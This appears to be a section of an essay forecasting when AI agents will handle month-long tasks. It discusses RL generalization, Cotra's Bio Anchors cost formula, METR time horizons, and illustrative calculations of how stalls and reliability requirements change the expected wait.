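Earlier agents usually had to find their first rewards by chance, but a pretrained model already succeeds at some hard tasks before any RL. If those agents stalled because they lacked prior knowledge, their stalls are a poor guide to how pretrained agents will perform.

Yao writes in *The Second Half* that RL "finally works and generalizes". He says researchers had long concentrated on algorithms and paid little attention to what an agent knows before it starts. Karpathy told Patel much the same about Universe. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks more generally that an ability is very hard to reach before the groundwork exists, and then tends to come quickly. On this view, a long stall doesn't rule out fast progress once it ends.

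Nobody knows in advance which groundwork is missing. In October 2025 many people believed that agents could not do substantial jobs until they could keep learning after training, or until researchers made some other large improvement. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reports that coding agents became far more useful within two months, with no progress he could see on any of these supposed obstacles. More computing power and more RL seemed enough to produce the gains.

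Karpathy was among those who changed their minds. Two months after calling agents "slop", he compared the new ones to a powerful alien tool. He was talking about programming, while his estimate of a decade was for agents that could do an employee's job. The two statements are therefore compatible, although Wiblin calls the change a complete reversal.

### What pretraining leaves unsolved

Patel gave reasons for doubt in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). An agent doing a small business's taxes would have to collect receipts from websites and emails, ask people for missing invoices, decide which expenses count and file the form. It might work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded, which makes each practice attempt expensive. Developers also have no large collection of recorded computer use for pretraining, so models start out knowing less about such work than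 about text.

Two Anthropic researchers told Patel that they expected agents to be able to do someone's taxes by the end of 2026. Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI would do taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person.

Writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord is concerned that RL may improve models less broadly than pretraining does. He points out that pretraining gives a model practice in thousands of subjects its developers never had in mind, from fashion to Ming dynasty politics, so a higher score on one subject used to come with gains in many others. RL gives practice only in the tasks developers choose. DeepMind had hoped its Atari agent would carry skills from one game to another, but found that training on one usually made it worse at learning the next.

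If Ord is right, benchmark scores will keep rising while abilities generalize less than they did in the years of pretraining. This is a hypothesis he has not measured. *Position*, by Han, Pari and colleagues, provides some support. It reports that language models' reasoning transferred poorly to algorithmic tasks in obscure programming languages. But such languages are an unusual test, and the experiments predate the agents of 2026.

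Many jobs also lack a clear reward, and SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* reports that reasoning models struggled to improve at such work. Wiblin collected several tests of what agents can do in less orderly work:

- **A simulated vending machine.** Models start with $500 and try to make as much money as possible. In a year their typical result rose from about $1,000 to $10,000, but the test's creators think a good human player would make more than $60,000.
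- **A real café in Stockholm.** The company Andon Labs put an AI system in charge. It hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but also ordered 120 eggs for a café that could not cook them. The bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.
- **A real shop in San Francisco.** Another AI manager handled daily operations fairly well but gave almost no thought to long-term strategy. The shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months.

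Most new cafés fail under human managers too, as Wiblin notes, and earlier models could not have run one at all. These are single trials, so they show that agents can do part of such work but give little evidence of how fast agents are improving. Wiblin knows of no test that could show whether the gap between orderly and messy tasks is growing or shrinking.

Greenblatt replied to Patel that the remaining problems are differences of degree. People also learn on the job by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which he compares to RL. AI systems are worse at judging their own work and need more experience to learn the same thing, but both weaknesses are shrinking. Developers can give a model much more practice than an employer can give one person, because all copies of the model share what it learns.

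A co-author of *AI 2027* agreed fairly closely with Patel's forecast about the taxes. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, because he expects AI to speed up AI research. They therefore disagree less about RL than about how much automated programmers would accelerate everything else.

The main disagreement about RL is over how much training on checkable tasks improves performance on other tasks. If the effect is strong, more of the same training might produce a good business manager. If it is weak, agents could become superhuman programmers but remain mediocre at running a small shop. Wiblin writes that outsiders still have little idea which is true, almost four years after ChatGPT appeared. AI companies may know from their own experiments, but they have not published an answer.

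### How Cotra estimated the cost of long tasks

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra turned the difficulty of long tasks into a forecast. Her report, known as Bio Anchors, used the human brain and other biological comparisons to estimate how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI system. It then asked when a developer could afford that much. A forum post, *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, quotes her formula for the cost of training, which amounts to

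$$C = F \times H \times D$$

F is the computing the model uses per second of thinking, where a second is roughly the amount of thinking a person does in that time. H is the number of seconds of thinking before the model gets feedback, and D is the number of separate pieces of feedback it needs, which grows with the size of the model. A model that predicts text gets feedback after about a second of thinking, while one that learns only from the results of month-long projects gets it after a month.

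With F and D fixed, the computing required grows in proportion to H. The resulting delay depends on how fast "effective computing" grows, meaning available computing adjusted for better algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year and that it actually grew about 10.7-fold. The table applies both rates to her formula.

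| Feedback arrives after | Cost compared with one second | Extra wait at 3.6-fold a year | Extra wait at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3,600 times | 6.4 years | 3.5 years |
| 8 hours | 28,800 times | 8.0 years | 4.3 years |
| 167 hours, about a month of work | 601,200 times | 10.4 years | 5.6 years |

Cotra could have made a more pessimistic assumption. In the earlier example of credit assignment, a task with ten times as many choices needed ten times as many attempts, so the total training required would grow a hundredfold, rather than tenfold as she assumed. But her formula is too pessimistic if a model can learn most of what it needs from quick feedback and practise long tasks only a little.

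In 2020 her middle estimate for H was several hours, mainly because she expected a transformative system to learn new skills as efficiently as a person does. To practise learning this way, a model might have to master an unfamiliar video game or branch of mathematics from scratch in every attempt.

By 2022 she thought this ability could come later, because a system that automated much of AI research would be enough to transform the world and could learn programming largely from short tasks. She also gave explicit weight to the possibility that developers would mainly train a larger GPT-3 and then add RL that needed far less data. Partly for these reasons, her median date moved from about 2050 to 2040. She had seen little evidence that long tasks could be learned with little training. She kept the formula but now thought a small H was more likely to be enough.

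DeepSeek's results support the revision, since R1-Zero's RL took less than 4% as much compute as pretraining. But the heavy compute demands of long horizons could return as tasks get longer. Ord reports that the first version of R1 used about 12,000 tokens per competition problem, and he guesses that agents need about a million for tasks that take people an hour and a half. At a million tokens per attempt, making as many attempts as R1-Zero did would take roughly three times as much compute as pretraining.

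Astral Codex Ten concludes that the assumptions about horizons made little difference to the overall forecast, since the high and low estimates roughly cancelled out. Cotra's larger error was to expect the efficiency of algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, a figure based mainly on one study of image recognition. Later estimates put it at 200%. With newer figures for this and other inputs, an updated version of her model gives a median of 2030 instead of 2043. The update shows which input mattered most, but it doesn't show that the method works, because nobody can yet say whether 2030 is right.

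Cotra has since underestimated progress again. In January 2026 she predicted that the best 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. A few weeks later METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra, who by then worked at METR, raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

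She also questioned whether very long tasks are a separate difficulty. Several people can divide a year-long software project into pieces that each take a few weeks, though they can't usefully divide the fixing of one small bug. An agent that reliably completed 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on a project of any size, with some copies managing others. Feedback would then come after each piece, and H would stop growing with the length of the project.

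Cotra doubts that dividing a long project into smaller tasks will fully work, because people on a project also rely on a general understanding that written plans do not capture. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could take two months. Hierarchical RL had the same problem in the 1990s, when dividing a task helped greatly but people had to do the dividing.

### A forecast with a stall in it

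A forecaster can use the record without choosing between the trend and the history of stalls. The following calculation is only an illustration. Suppose an agent completes tasks of 16 hours half the time, roughly where METR's measurements stood in early 2026. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so the number of doublings needed is

$$\log_2\left(\frac{167}{16}\right) \approx 3.4$$

This takes 14 months at four months per doubling and 24 months at seven. The middle estimate is 18 months, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 9 and 36 months. A complete stall might also come first and add 60 months.

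| Chance of a five-year stall | Median wait | 90th percentile | Chance of waiting more than five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18 months | 36 months | 1% |
| 30% | 24 months | 83 months | 31% |
| 50% | 65 months | 88 months | 51% |
| 80% | 75 months | 94 months | 80% |

A 30% chance of a stall delays the median by only six months, because most of the probability still follows the trend, but it delays the 90th percentile by almost four years. The chance of success within 18 months falls from 50% to 35%, so anyone preparing for an early arrival would still have to do much the same.

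The median jumps only when the chance of a stall approaches one half, so it matters a lot whether a forecaster accepts the 80% from Laplace's rule. The 30% figure is a judgment between that and the 8% from counting years. It allows for how people chose the three cases and for the steady growth in horizons so far. The five-year stall is also only an example, since agents needed about three years to get past *Montezuma's Revenge* and the stall after TD-Gammon lasted about two decades.

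Physical limits could also slow progress, most likely around 2030. Patel wrote in 2025 that training compute could not keep growing fourfold a year beyond this decade, and Wiblin expects AI to be using a huge share of the world's new chips by then. These limits matter more for forecasts of year-long tasks than of month-long ones, because a 2,000-hour task is seven doublings away, or 28 to 49 months, which leaves more time for a slowdown to begin.

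If Ord is right about how poorly RL scales, another large gain would take about 10,000 times as much RL training. Once RL uses a large share of all computing, it can grow only as fast as total computing. At the recent rate of 3.6-fold a year, a 10,000-fold increase would take about seven years. Epoch AI replies that RL has probably become much more efficient since the models Ord studied, which would shorten that time.

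Published forecasts have a similar shape. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, gives AI a 25% chance of being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. In his most likely scenario this happens in 2031, three years before his median. He allows for very late dates partly because he might be wrong about everything and partly because some people he respects expect slow progress.

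The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) also combines forecasts from several methods, weighting those based on revenue, time horizons and how much AI speeds up programmers. It gives the most weight to the speed-up, partly because it is less clear what time horizon would amount to automated programming.

### Which definition of competence matters most

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, had accepted 2025 as the year of agents one day before he came across Karpathy's interview. He found that he and Karpathy meant different things by "agent". Forecasts of long-horizon competence differ in the same way, mainly in how reliable the agent must be and what kind of work it must do.

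If success rates fall with task length as steeply as GPT-5's did on METR's tasks, an agent needs a 50% horizon much longer than a month to complete month-long tasks reliably.

| Required success on tasks of 167 hours | Doublings from a 16-hour horizon | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| 80% | 5.9 | 24 months | 41 months |
| 90% | 7.3 | 29 months | 51 months |
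| 99% | 11.7 | 47 months | 82 months |

Requiring 99% reliability instead of 50% adds three to five years to the wait. This estimate extrapolates far beyond METR's data, and the wait would be shorter if developers made agents more consistent without also lengthening the tasks they can do.

There is no comparable trend for open-ended work. Wiblin mentions a new test, AA-Briefcase, that gives models a month's work in fields such as product management, with thousands of disorganised files. The best model fully completed a task about 3% of the time. On a curve like METR's, that corresponds to a 50% horizon of about two hours. The comparison is rough, because a task counts as complete only if every part is right.

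Starting from a two-hour horizon, an agent needs about 6.3 doublings to complete half of such tasks. That takes 25 to 44 months if open-ended work improves as fast as software, and 50 to 88 months if it improves half as fast. On current data, requiring 99% reliability delays the forecast more than requiring open-ended work does, unless open-ended work improves less than about half as fast as software.

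In practice the two requirements often occur together. An employer can accept an 80% success rate when work is easy to check, because someone can see and correct the failures. Mistakes in work that is hard to check go unnoticed, so the agent has to be right almost every time. Doing open-ended, month-long work with 99% reliability would take about 14.6 doublings, or five to eight and a half years even if progress were as fast as in software. That forecast also depends most on skills transferring to new kinds of work, which is where earlier hopes for RL most often failed.
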